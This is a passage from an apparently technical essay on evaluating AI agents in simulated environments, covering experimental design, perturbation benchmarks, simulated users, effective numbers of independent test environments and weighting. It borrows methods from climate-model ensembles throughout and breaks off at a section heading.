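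Each factor then needs a range with a stated reason, such as the range in customers' usage records. Testing only the ends of a range is risky because it can miss behaviour that occurs between them. In the miniature climate model, making the seasonal cycle 10% stronger produced distinctive behaviour in the first 40 years, but making it 30% stronger removed that behaviour and changed the long-term climate instead. Small changes can also have large effects, as when moving another parameter by an eighth turned chaotic variation into a regular cycle. De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth advise modellers to decide in advance what behaviour would disqualify a run. Agent evaluators should likewise decide in advance when an environment counts as broken, because it is tempting to discard awkward results afterwards.

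Next, evaluators *stratify*, which means fixing how many runs each kind of work gets. If kind $h$ has share $w_h$ of the work and pass rate $p_h$, the most precise overall estimate comes from giving it a number of runs proportional to

$$w_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

To plan 300 runs for the reference mix, the office-agent supplier would give 94 to tidy folders, 144 to cluttered ones and 62 to email. If it intends to report the worst case over its uncertainty set, it should plan for the worst-case mix instead, which gives 53, 157 and 90.

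The last step is to choose combinations of levels. A *full factorial* design tests all of them, but there are soon too many to run. A *pairwise* design uses just enough runs to pair every level of each factor with every level of every other factor at least once. It is good at finding failures that need two conditions together. For factors that vary continuously, such as screen contrast or network delay, a *space-filling* design is usually better. One common type, the Latin hypercube, divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice exactly once. With 30 runs, evaluators would try 30 different contrasts and 30 different delays, so they are less likely to miss a threshold in the middle of a range.

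### Five factors and 30 runs

An evaluator wants to know what makes the office agent fail at preparing a client summary, and chooses five factors with three levels each:

| Factor | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: permissions | Exactly what the task needs | Far too wide | Agent must ask for one file |
| B: screen layout | Standard | Buttons moved | Pop-up over the menu |
| C: obsolete drafts per current file | 1 | 3 | 9 |
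| D: request | Names the file | Names the client | Names only the meeting |
| E: fault | None | Login expires once | File locked for ten minutes |

Five factors with three levels each give $3^5=243$ combinations, and there is money for 30 runs. Changing one factor at a time from a standard office takes 11 settings, which include only 50 of the 90 possible pairs of levels and never combine a vague request with a cluttered office. A pairwise design can include all 90 pairs, also in 11 settings.

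With 30 runs, the evaluator can do better still by using an *orthogonal array*, a plan in which every pair of levels occurs equally often. Run all 27 combinations of A, B and C, and set the other two factors by

$$D=(A+B+C)\bmod 3,\qquad E=(A+2B)\bmod 3$$

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by three. For example, $A=1$, $B=2$ and $C=0$ give $D=0$ and $E=2$: permissions are too wide, a pop-up covers the menu, there is one draft per file, the request names the file, and the file is locked.

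Every level now occurs in nine runs and every pair of levels in three. All 27 combinations of levels occur once for every trio of factors except A, B and E. If permissions and layout cause trouble only in combination, faults could appear to be the cause. The evaluator should therefore assign those three letters to the factors that seem least likely to interact. The evaluator can use the three remaining runs to repeat a surprising failure.

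Thirty runs are still enough to detect only large effects. With a pass rate near 65%, the difference between two levels of a factor has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Changing one factor at a time would raise that to about 40 points, because each comparison would use fewer than three runs per setting. In the orthogonal array, every run contributes to the estimates for all five factors.

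Suppose the agent does nine runs at each level of clutter and passes 8 with one draft per file, 6 with three drafts and 3 with nine drafts. That drop is large enough to take seriously. The overall pass rate is 63%, but this gives each level equal weight because the design uses each equally often. In a firm where 60% of the work has light clutter, 30% has medium and 10% has heavy, the rate would be 77%, provided the other factors occurred in equal thirds. Evaluators still need the deployment distribution, or a set of them, to turn the effects that a design measures into a forecast.

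### How HAAF sets its weights

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Benchmark Islands* that evaluators should design test suites around the deployment distribution. Their Holographic Agent Assessment Framework (HAAF) begins with an audit of seven benchmarks on eight dimensions, graded by the researchers' own qualitative judgement. None makes operational constraints or the severity of consequences a core target, and none meaningfully covers social context. Some of these gaps are expected, because two of the benchmarks, HaluEval and JailbreakBench, test hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks rather than agents' work.

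To fill such gaps, HAAF would choose a set of scenarios $Q$ that maximises

$$\alpha\,\text{Cov}(Q)+\beta\,\text{Risk}(Q)+\eta\,\text{Comp}(Q)-\gamma\,\text{Red}(Q)$$

The terms stand for coverage of the scenario space, high-consequence cases, cases that combine several pressures, and redundancy. Each scenario also gets a weight that should reflect how common it is in deployment and how serious a failure would be. Qi and colleagues describe the formula as a design principle rather than a recipe.

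Their experiment used 100 synthetic scenarios with five simulated tools and weighted each by severity, from 1 to 5, but not by deployment frequency. The paper leaves the use of deployment logs to future work. The scores compare 13 systems on difficult cases and show that systems with similar overall scores can have different weaknesses, but they don't estimate performance in use. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, broke the rules in 17 of the 100 scenarios, for a severity-weighted score of 0.216. All 17 were among the 40 scenarios about safety and social pressure. If situations like those 40 made up 1% of real requests and the model behaved the same way, it would break the rules in about 0.4% of requests.

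### Changed scenes, noise and drifting rules

Robotics has some of the most thorough perturbation tests. LIBERO is a popular simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects on a table, and the best control policies now complete nearly all of its tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 22 static shifts, made before the robot starts, and 20 runtime interventions, made while it works. For instance, an object moves, the camera angle changes, or an obstacle appears in the arm's path.

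On the benchmark, 17 policies attempted eight tasks. Under normal conditions, they passed 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts. Static shifts lowered each policy's average pass rate by 25 to 42 points, and runtime interventions lowered it by 17 to 33 points, with a mean of 26.5. The policies' ranking also changed. FastWAM outperformed $\pi_{0.5}$ under normal conditions (97.8% to 93.3%) but did worse under runtime interventions (70.1% to 73.8%).

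The timing of a change can matter as much as the change itself. The robot policy LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when an object's destination was changed before the task began, but only 29.2% when it was changed during the task. For camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when the change came before the task and 60.8% when it came during the task, perhaps because the robot had already done part of the task with the view it was used to. An evaluator of an office agent could vary timing too, by moving a button either before the task or halfway through it.

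Combining shifts had the largest effect. Five policies each passed about 70% to 99% of attempts under each of four shifts alone, but only 9% to 13% when two or three of these occurred together. One policy, Cosmos, passed 87.5% with one shift and 99.2% with another. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it would pass about 87% with both, but it passed only 12.9%.

The creators take this as evidence that robustness to single shifts doesn't carry over to combinations. But all five policies scored close to 12.5%, or one task in eight, so the combinations may instead have made seven of the eight tasks impossible. Reviewers checked 1,648 shifted tasks for feasibility, over six rounds and more than 82 hours of video. However, 40 tasks with 42 single shifts each already make 1,680, so the reviewed set appears to contain only single shifts. Until somebody shows that a person or a policy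 can complete the combined tasks, these scores are weak evidence about robots. Anyone who uses a pairwise design needs the same check, because two conditions that are each feasible alone can make a task impossible when combined.

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested language models in a grid game where the agent sees only part of the map and has to collect three keys and leave through a door. For each game, they randomly drew the noise in the agent's observations from 0 to 20% and the chance that a move fails from 0 to 10%. The game's conditions shifted every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the agent could jump to another place. Every 100 steps, the agent's abilities drifted, so that moves failed more often or looking around carried a higher penalty.

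Five models, all since overtaken, played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2 won 48% on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking was unstable. Gemini 3 Pro won most often on the small and large grids, but on the middle one it won 28% of games and Gemini 3 Flash won 42%. With 50 games each, that 14-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

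The experiment also shows that a factor can be included in a design but rarely take effect. Excluding one model that won only a single game, the models' winning games averaged between 23 and 85 steps, so most wins probably came before the agent's abilities first drifted at step 100. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one factor at a time with all the others switched off, using five games for each data point. Five games leave a standard error of up to 22 points, and tests with the other factors switched off cannot detect combined effects.

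### Generated environments and simulated users

Writing hundreds of environments by hand takes a lot of work, so evaluators increasingly have AI models write them, as in OfficeTown. Evaluators can keep some control by fixing the levels of each factor themselves and having the model fill in the files, names and messages.

The generator still produces patterns that are not on the list of factors. For example, it may produce much the same mess every time it is asked for a messy folder, and an agent based on the same model may find that mess unusually easy to follow. A person should therefore check a sample of the generated offices to see whether each factor came out as planned, whether the task is solvable, and whether the offices differ in any other way.

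Researchers have examined simulated users more closely than any other generated part of the environment. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on retail tasks from τ-Bench, in which an agent helps a customer change or return orders. They changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most benchmarks use a single simulated user, so their scores include an unreported effect of this size from the choice of user model.

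Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, according to how many of five simulated conversations had succeeded. American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time on average, not far from the 50% that the six levels imply for simulated users. But the errors at individual levels were large and partly cancelled:

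| Success with simulated users | Success with American participants |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

The first row overstates the problem. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five attempts about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks scored zero by chance. The second row is harder to explain by chance. The average over all 115 retail tasks was about 68%, so selecting tasks that scored 60% should, if anything, have made them look slightly harder than they are. However, each row is based on only three tasks.

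The success rate also depended on who the customer was. It was 50.6% for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A simulator that speaks in one default way lacks this variation, so its single pass rate doesn't show which customers the agent serves badly.

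In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 airline and retail tasks. People gave information bit by bit and objected when the agent made mistakes. Simulators were more cooperative, tended to supply everything at once, and changed course after an error without objecting. The researchers conclude that this creates an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. On their 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while a comparison between two groups of people scored 92.7. Newer models may imitate people better, but greater general ability had helped little. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

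The index combines how users talk, how they rate the agent and how often the agent succeeds. Only the success rate matters directly for estimating a pass rate, and the gap there was much smaller. With tasks grouped by difficulty, success rates with GPT-4o as the user differed from those with people by 9.6 points on average, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. A simulator that imitates customers poorly can therefore still measure pass rates tolerably well, although evaluators can't know this without running some tests with human users.

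Evaluators can combine the two by giving all tasks to simulated users and a random subset to people as well:

$$\hat T = \bar m_{\text{simulated, all tasks}} + \overline{\left(m_{\text{human}}-m_{\text{simulated}}\right)}_{\text{subset}}$$

The simulated conversations make the estimate more precise, and the human subset corrects their average bias. This correction depends on how well the human sample represents real customers. In both studies, paid volunteers acted out instructions about orders and flights that were not theirs, and a customer about to miss a real flight may behave differently from both the volunteers and the simulated users.

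### Whether variation ever leaves the family

A sceptic could object that all of these designs keep the assumptions of the environment they start from. A simulated office with nine drafts per file and an expired login still reflects the same builder's idea of what a client summary is. Tebaldi and Knutti's warning about varying the parameters of one climate model applies fully here.

The objection holds for overall pass rates, which can be wrong by the same amount in every variant. It applies less to the effects of individual factors. If vague requests lower the agent's pass rate by 30 points in one simulated office, they probably lower it somewhat in others, and evaluators can test this by making the builder a factor. The 27-run array can hold up to 13 three-level factors, so adding three builders as a sixth factor would take no extra runs. It would, however, mean paying for three offices,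 and more of the combined effects would become impossible to separate. Comparing builders would also show whether results depend on the builder, as they seemed to depend on the expert who picked the files in WorkWorlds.

Another weakness of published designs is that developers can train on them. LIBERO-Pro2.0 reports results for $\pi_{0.5}$ after extra training on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks. On other tasks with the same types of shift, the model's success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles in the arm's path, but reached only 20.8% with camera changes. The improvement with obstacles could mean that the model learned to avoid obstacles in general, or only the ones in this benchmark. Finding out which would require testing it on a different kind of obstacle, preferably one designed by a different benchmark builder.

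Using more builders doesn't remove the errors they share. The 31 simulators in the study by Zhou and colleagues included commercial models, open models and four trained specially to imitate people, and even the best fell well short of human likeness. Averaging results across all 31 would give a very precise estimate of how the agent performs, but with customers who are more polite than real ones.

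## When environments count as independent evidence

Test offices can share errors, just as simulated customers do. If a supplier tests its agent in 54 offices, the results may provide far less evidence about real offices than 54 independent tests would. The *effective number* is the number of independent test offices that would provide as much information as the actual, correlated ones. To calculate it, researchers must decide what "independent" means, and climate scientists have used the word in at least four ways.

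### Four meanings of independence

In statistics, two events $A$ and $B$ are independent if learning that $B$ happened does not change the probability of $A$, so that $P(A\mid B)=P(A)$. Test environments are almost never independent in this sense, because an agent that does well in one office will probably do well in the next. *Conditional independence* given the truth $S$ is more useful:

$$P(A\mid B,S)=P(A\mid S)$$

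Suppose an agent passes 65% of a firm's real tasks but 75% of the tasks in a test office. If knowing this gives evaluators reason to expect its score in a second test office to be too high as well, the two offices' errors are dependent.

*On the meaning of independence in climate science* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2017) shows that researchers assume a lot when they treat errors as independent. Climate models' errors are correlated, and the models' average doesn't converge on the observations as the number of models grows. If the errors of nineteen models were independent, the models would put the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 3.2 ± 0.3°C with 95% confidence, and scientists could narrow that range as far as they liked just by building more models.

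Other researchers define independence by *development history*, so two models are independent if they have no common ancestors. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes the most thorough attempt, in which Boé counted the whole components (atmosphere, ocean, land or sea ice) that each pair of models shared. Even one shared component made two models' results measurably more alike. But ancestry is hard to trace, because much of the source code is not public and centres borrow single components from each other, so a model can have several parents. Boé treated two components as the same if they had the same major version number, but centres probably don't number their versions consistently.

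Separate histories also don't guarantee independent errors. In *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5*, Huang, Hammerling and colleagues (2020) point out that groups that never collaborate still use similar physical assumptions and computing methods, so their errors will tend to correlate. Likewise, benchmark builders who have never met may all prefer tasks whose results a program can check.

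A third approach measures the *distance between outputs*, regardless of ancestry. Masson and Knutti grouped climate models by how similar their temperature and rainfall were, and the resulting family tree closely matched what was known about shared components. This needs no source code, but two models can produce the same temperatures through different mechanisms. There is also no obvious distance at which models become independent. Worse, the method can penalise accuracy. If two models are each within one degree of the observations, they can't be more than two degrees apart, so they may look like duplicates compared with two much less accurate models that are further apart.

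Annan and Hargreaves prefer to ask whether a model provides *new information given what is already included*. They imagine a researcher who sees unlabelled maps from 24 climate models and must identify the one from a model called CSIRO3.0. With no other information, the researcher gives each map a probability of 1/24, or about 0.04. After seeing a labelled map from CSIRO3.5, a later version from the same centre, the researcher can sensibly favour the maps that look most like it. Annan and Hargreaves ranked the maps by similarity and assigned probabilities in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

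Over nine pairs of models from the same centre, and maps of temperature, rainfall and air pressure, this rule gave the correct map a typical probability of 0.09. So models from one centre are not independent given the rest of the ensemble. The dependence is moderate, since the rule would have given 0.26 if the sibling had always been the closest match. In another version of the test, each model's results were predicted from the average of the others. Mixing in 40% of the sibling's results reduced the error by about 10%, although for most pairs the sibling alone predicted slightly less accurately than the average.

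On this definition, independence depends on what the researcher knows. Someone who doesn't know how to use one model's results to predict another's has to treat the two as independent. Coincidental similarity doesn't count as dependence either. Annan and Hargreaves found that a CNRM model and a GFDL model had unusually similar temperature maps but no obvious relationship. They would not give such models less weight, because separate teams may have converged on something true.

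### Where good models should agree

All climate models are meant to represent the same Earth, so some agreement between them is a sign of quality. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that where observations establish how a process works, good models should all represent it the same way. Sharing the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of how fluids flow, does not make two models less independent. Independence matters where the evidence leaves modellers a choice, such as in the formulas for clouds too small for the model's grid.

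Even for a single formula, it is hard to tell from the results whether two models are independent. Two very different cloud formulas may produce the same climate because the rest of the model is insensitive to clouds. A poor formula may also look good because it happens to cancel an error elsewhere in the model.

In a simulated office, the spreadsheet program should add up a column correctly, and users without permission should be unable to open a folder. Evaluators don't need six independent versions of these features. But builders usually have to guess how vaguely managers phrase their requests or how often a colleague has locked a file. If six builders took their guesses from the same blog post, their offices provide only one independent estimate of how people behave.

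With better records, builders have fewer things to guess independently. Once a supplier has counted the obsolete drafts in 200 customers' folders, all its test offices should reproduce that distribution. If one builder's offices have far fewer obsolete drafts than the records show, the builder has made a mistake rather than added useful diversity.

### Two effective numbers

To turn dependence into an effective number, researchers start with the correlation matrix of the $M$ members. Its entry $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between members $i$ and $j$, and every member correlates perfectly with itself. The matrix has $M$ eigenvalues, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_M$, which measure how much of the total variation lies along each of $M$ perpendicular directions. They always add up to $M$. If the members are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1. If the members are identical, one eigenvalue is $M$ and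 the rest are zero. The formula

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

gives $M$ for uncorrelated members and 1 for identical ones.

The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the matrix contains $M$ ones and $M(M-1)$ entries of $\rho$, so

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M^2}{M+M(M-1)\rho^2}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho^2}$$

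For 54 members with a correlation of 0.7, this comes to about 2.0.

An evaluator who wants an average pass rate needs a different number. If each environment's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\big[1+(M-1)\rho\big]$$

With $N$ independent environments it would be $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives

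$$M_{\text{mean}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

which is about 1.4 for the same 54 members. The only difference between the formulas is that one squares the correlation, but this matters a great deal when correlations are small:

| Correlation between any two of 54 members | Effective number from eigenvalues | Effective number for an average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 17.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
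| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the suite varies in about 17 ways, yet its average is no more precise than the average of five independent environments. Building more environments would hardly help, because $M_{\text{mean}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 5 here.

The eigenvalue formula also ignores the sign of a correlation, because it squares it. Suppose the errors of two test offices have a correlation of −0.9, so that one office is nearly always too easy for an agent when the other is too hard. The formula counts them as 1.1 offices. But their average is as accurate as the average of 20 offices with independent errors, because their errors almost cancel. An evaluator who dropped one of them as a duplicate would make the estimate much worse.

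### Twenty-four climate models

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, applied the eigenvalue formula to 24 models from CMIP's third phase. They mapped each model's errors in 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloudiness and wind. The error at each place was the model's average minus the observed average for 1979–1999, divided by the observed variability there. The models' maps had a lot in common. For rainfall from December to February, the correlation with the average error map was 0.81 for the most typical model and still 0.52 for the least typical.

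Pennell and Reichler then removed the part of each map that matched the average error, and counted the independent models in what was left. The eigenvalue formula gave about 7.5, and a method based on the correlations between pairs of places gave about 9. When they kept the shared error, the eigenvalue formula gave three to four. They estimated that a 25th model would add 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

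Shared ancestry explains little of this. After the shared error was removed, nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated maps, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But dropping six of these related models raised the effective number by less than 10%.

Some of the shortfall could be due to chance. Unrelated maps still correlate a little, especially smooth ones, which contain few independent locations. For $M$ unrelated maps with $n$ independent locations each, the eigenvalue formula gives roughly $Mn/(M+n)$, so 24 maps with 11 locations each would count as about 7.5. As this would predict, Pennell and Reichler found the lowest numbers, around 3, for smooth quantities such as temperature high in the atmosphere, and the highest, around 15, for patchy ones such as rainfall. They report that both methods worked well on artificial data, but a comparison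 with unrelated maps of the same smoothness would be more convincing.

Annan and Hargreaves object, more basically, that treating the ensemble as eight independent models implies too much confidence, given the limitations that all climate models share. If each model were independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all eight would err in the same direction would be only 1 in 128. The models' range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, 2.1 to 4.4°C, would then contain the true value with 99% probability. The later review mentioned earlier supports their objection, because its 90% range of 2.2 to 4.9°C leaves much more than a 1% chance of a value above 4.4°C.

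Pennell and Reichler removed the error that the models share, so their number doesn't measure how far the models as a group may be from the Earth. Likewise, if eight test offices from unrelated builders all lack expired logins, the true pass rate may be lower than all eight results.

The lower count, three to four, is also weaker evidence against the models' independence than it seems. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a view on which the Earth is like one more draw from the distribution that produced the models. Each model's error is then the difference between its own draw and the Earth's. Because all the errors share the Earth's draw, any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even if people developed the models entirely separately. With $\rho=0.5$, the formula gives a count of 3.6 for 24 models, so one would expect a count of three to four from models that differ from each other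 as much as they differ from the Earth. But for long-term averages, which a perfect model could reproduce, other researchers would expect independent models to have uncorrelated errors, and by that standard three to four is very low.

Agent evaluators can avoid this ambiguity because they can compare their test offices with more than one real office. With a single customer as the reference, that customer's peculiarities affect every error and produce the same correlation of 0.5. Using the average of $C$ similar customers instead reduces the correlation from this source to $1/(C+1)$, or 0.1 with nine customers.

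### The same formula on benchmark scores

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applies the eigenvalue formula to AI benchmarks. Sha and Zhao record passes and fails in a table with a row for each task and a column for each AI system. They subtract each task's average pass rate so that hard and easy tasks count alike, then calculate the effective number of tasks from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, they use each model's scores on the six component benchmarks instead of its results on single tasks.

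| Benchmark | Tasks or scores | AI systems | Effective number | If all tasks or scores were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 4,576 | 1.7 | 6 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | 98 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | 106 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 1,140 | 153 | 29 | 135 |

The last column uses the same $Mn/(M+n)$ approximation as before, with AI systems in place of locations.

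BFCL has 20 categories, but three of them (simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript) rank the systems nearly the same way. BigCodeBench looks far more varied, but only eight of its dimensions stood out from those in randomly shuffled data, and only two or three reappeared reliably when Sha and Zhao split the systems in half. They describe the effective number as an upper bound for screening and estimate that pass-or-fail scores roughly double it.

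In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared whole benchmarks. They converted existing benchmarks to a common format and ran eight models, each in two harnesses, on 6,627 tasks from 54 of them. Then they picked benchmarks one at a time, favouring those that added the most. After they had picked 12, each of the other 42 ranked the agents much like at least one of the 12 (a rank correlation of 0.7 or more). A single factor accounted for most of the variation in scores, and the harnesses added a second factor. When one factor accounts for more than half of the variation, the effective number must be below $1/0.5^2=4$.

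Twelve is therefore not an effective number. It depends on the threshold, and a correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half the variance in one benchmark unexplained by the other. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 16 combinations of model and harness. With 16 independent agents, a measured correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is greater because each model appears twice. Picking the best match out of 12 also favours correlations that are high by chance.

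In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial reasoning from images or video. Ten are multiple-choice tests, and two ask the model to point at a place in an image. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.487, which implies an effective number of at most 3.3 benchmarks. Two pairs were close substitutes, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. Merging each pair into one score moved 22 of the 51 models by three or more places in the overall ranking, so including both benchmarks from a pair can noticeably change a leaderboard.

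The audit also included a search for a smaller suite, built from benchmarks whose scores varied widely across models and were not predicted by the benchmarks already chosen. Four benchmarks kept 78.5% of the total on this measure, which helps a laboratory that wants to rank models using fewer benchmarks. However, none of the 12 benchmarks measures whether a robot succeeds at a physical task, so the audit can't show that the four are enough to predict performance in a warehouse.

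### General ability looks like duplication

Pennell and Reichler apply the formula to errors against observations, while the benchmark studies apply it to scores. The benchmark studies did not subtract the agents' performance in deployment from those scores, because nobody had those figures. A low effective number therefore means something different in the benchmark studies than it does in Pennell and Reichler.

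Suppose that every environment in a suite aims to measure the same thing, the agent's performance in use $T(a)$, and that environment $j$ gives agent $a$ the score

$$x_j(a)=T(a)+e_j(a)$$

If the errors $e_j$ are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the scores from any two environments, calculated across agents, is

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

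If agents' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and each environment adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores from any two environments have a correlation of $225/325\approx0.69$. Applied to these scores, the eigenvalue formula counts 54 environments as about two. But because the errors are independent, all 54 count in full when estimating one agent's true pass rate, and the average has a standard error of only 1.4 points. If every environment were perfect, the scores would correlate at 1 and the formula would give an effective number of one, its lowest possible value, even though the suite would be as accurate as possible.

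The formula can also miss errors that affect every agent equally. If all 54 environments inflated every agent's score by ten points, the correlations between them wouldn't change, and the formula could still give a large effective number. Shi and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own suite. In four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, the conversion software never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. When every agent fails a task, its scores don't vary between agents, so an analysis of correlations can't detect what is wrong with it.

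There is good evidence that much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from general ability. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general ability from nine other benchmarks, which test skills other than spatial reasoning, such as reading documents and answering science questions. This estimate correlated at 0.95 with the main factor in the 12 spatial benchmarks. After they removed general ability from the scores, the average strength of correlation fell from 0.487 to 0.250, which raises the upper limit on the effective number from 3.3 to about 7. The number of pairs with a correlation above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6.

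The two substitute pairs kept correlations of about 0.8, so the tests within each pair share something specific. Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that each pair measures the same skill. That is plausible, but shared images or a shared flaw in the questions could also produce the correlation. Removing general ability also removes anything else that raises scores everywhere. If some developers train their models on benchmark questions, those models will do well on both sets of tests, and the analysis will count this as general ability.

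The result also depends on which systems researchers include. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) attributes some high correlations between unrelated benchmarks to the sample, because only frontier models had scores on both, and the strongest of these tended to lead on every benchmark. In Sha and Zhao's data, a mathematics benchmark and a benchmark of reasoning about stories correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 well-known ones. For SWE-bench Verified, the effective number fell by 28% as agents improved, and adding one randomly chosen older agent to the recent ones usually raised it again. A benchmark's effective number can therefore change whenever somebody releases an agent, unlike a climate model's error map, which stays the same when another centre joins CMIP.

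These studies are still useful for their main purpose, which is to avoid paying for tests that rank today's agents in the same order. Shi and colleagues found that three tasks per benchmark reproduced the full ranking with an average correlation of 0.92. But a supplier that needs to know whether its agent will pass 55% or 70% of a customer's tasks can't discard the other tasks, because a ranking doesn't determine the pass rate.

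### Data that would show shared errors

To count independent environments the way Pennell and Reichler counted climate models, evaluators would need to measure each environment's errors. An error would be an agent's pass rate on one kind of work in the environment minus its pass rate on the same work in real offices. Kinds of work would correspond to places on the map in the climate analysis. With eight agents and 20 kinds of work, each environment would have 160 errors, enough to estimate the correlation between two environments' errors to within about 0.16 if the errors within each environment were independent of one another. They won't be entirely independent, so the estimate would be less precise. A correlation doesn't reflect an error that is the same everywhere, so evaluators should also report each environment's average error.

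They could then check which shared features go with correlated errors, much as Boé did with the components of climate models:

| What to record for each environment | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Builder, and any AI model that wrote the files | Whether one builder's offices are all too tidy |
| Template behind each task | Whether 40 tasks are really one task with different names |
| Tools, harness and conversion software | Whether one fault affects tasks from many benchmarks |
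| Simulated user and grader | Whether patient users or strict graders shift every score |
| Known test errors and their causes | Whether removing faulty tasks also removes the correlation |

We can't safely guess which of these features matter. In BigCodeBench, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of only 0.06 between how much two tasks' software libraries overlapped and how similar their patterns of passes and failures were. A hundred tasks had an effective number of about 18 when they came from a single library and about 19 when they came from seven. Sha and Zhao suspect that the structure of the work matters more. In SWE-bench, every task follows the same sequence of reading a bug report, finding the code, editing it and running tests, and the results are about twice as strongly correlated across tasks as in BigCodeBench. But different agents attempted the two benchmarks, and a wider range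 of ability among SWE-bench's agents would also raise the correlations.

Test errors are common enough to record separately. When Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest candidate tasks for a new benchmark, about a third were broken. In one, the tests required exact labels and log messages that were not in the instructions. One person's slip affects a single task, but an error in a template may affect hundreds, which will then all fail correct solutions for the same reason.

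Suppose such records showed that the errors of two environments have a correlation of 0.5 if they come from the same builder and are otherwise independent. Nine environments from each of six builders would then be worth

$$\frac{54}{1+8\times0.5}=10.8$$

independent environments for estimating an average. However many more the six builders made, the total would never exceed 12. One environment each from 13 builders would be worth more than all of them. A supplier with money for more tests should therefore look for new builders first, even if each charges several times as much for its first office.

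Few suppliers have deployment results for enough agents to do this calculation yet. Until then, they can adapt the test that Annan and Hargreaves used. An evaluator predicts the agents' pass rates in a new office from their averages in all the other offices, which already reflect general ability. The evaluator then adds the results from another office by the same builder. If the prediction improves, the two offices are partly duplicates. The test needs no deployment data, but it can't detect an error that every office shares, because the averages already contain it.

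## How much weight each environment should get

An evaluator who finds that two test offices are partly duplicates still has to decide how much each should count in the average. The usual choice is *equal weighting*, which counts every member of an ensemble the same and which climate scientists call model democracy, or "one model, one vote". Under equal weighting, the mix of offices a supplier builds determines how much weight each kind gets. If the supplier builds forty offices with tidy folders and ten without, the offices with tidy folders get 80% of the weight.

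### What equal weighting assumes

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, list four assumptions behind equal weighting and reject all of them. Each can fail for test offices too:

| Assumption | Why it fails for climate models | A similar failure in test offices |
|---|---|---|
| The members are reasonably independent | Centres reuse each other's ideas and code | One template produces forty offices |
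| They are equally plausible | Some models reproduce today's climate much worse than others | Some offices contain no obsolete files at all |
| They scatter around the truth | Shared limitations can push all of them to the same side | Every simulated user is too patient |
| Their range represents the real uncertainty | The range is too wide if it includes absurd models, and too narrow if all of them lack the same process | No office has an expired login |

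Equal weighting has lasted because the alternatives also have problems. Nobody can check a projection for 2100 yet, so it is unclear how much a climate model's fit to past rainfall should increase trust in its projections of future rainfall. Putting most of the weight on a few models is risky, and some scientists consider it inappropriate to drop models from an international assessment.

Knutti and colleagues suggest asking which climate models are adequate for predicting one particular quantity, instead of which model is best. A model could then get a high weight for sea ice and a low one for rainfall. Similarly, a test office might be a good guide to how well an agent finds files but a poor guide to whether it respects permissions.

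### A formula for realism and duplication

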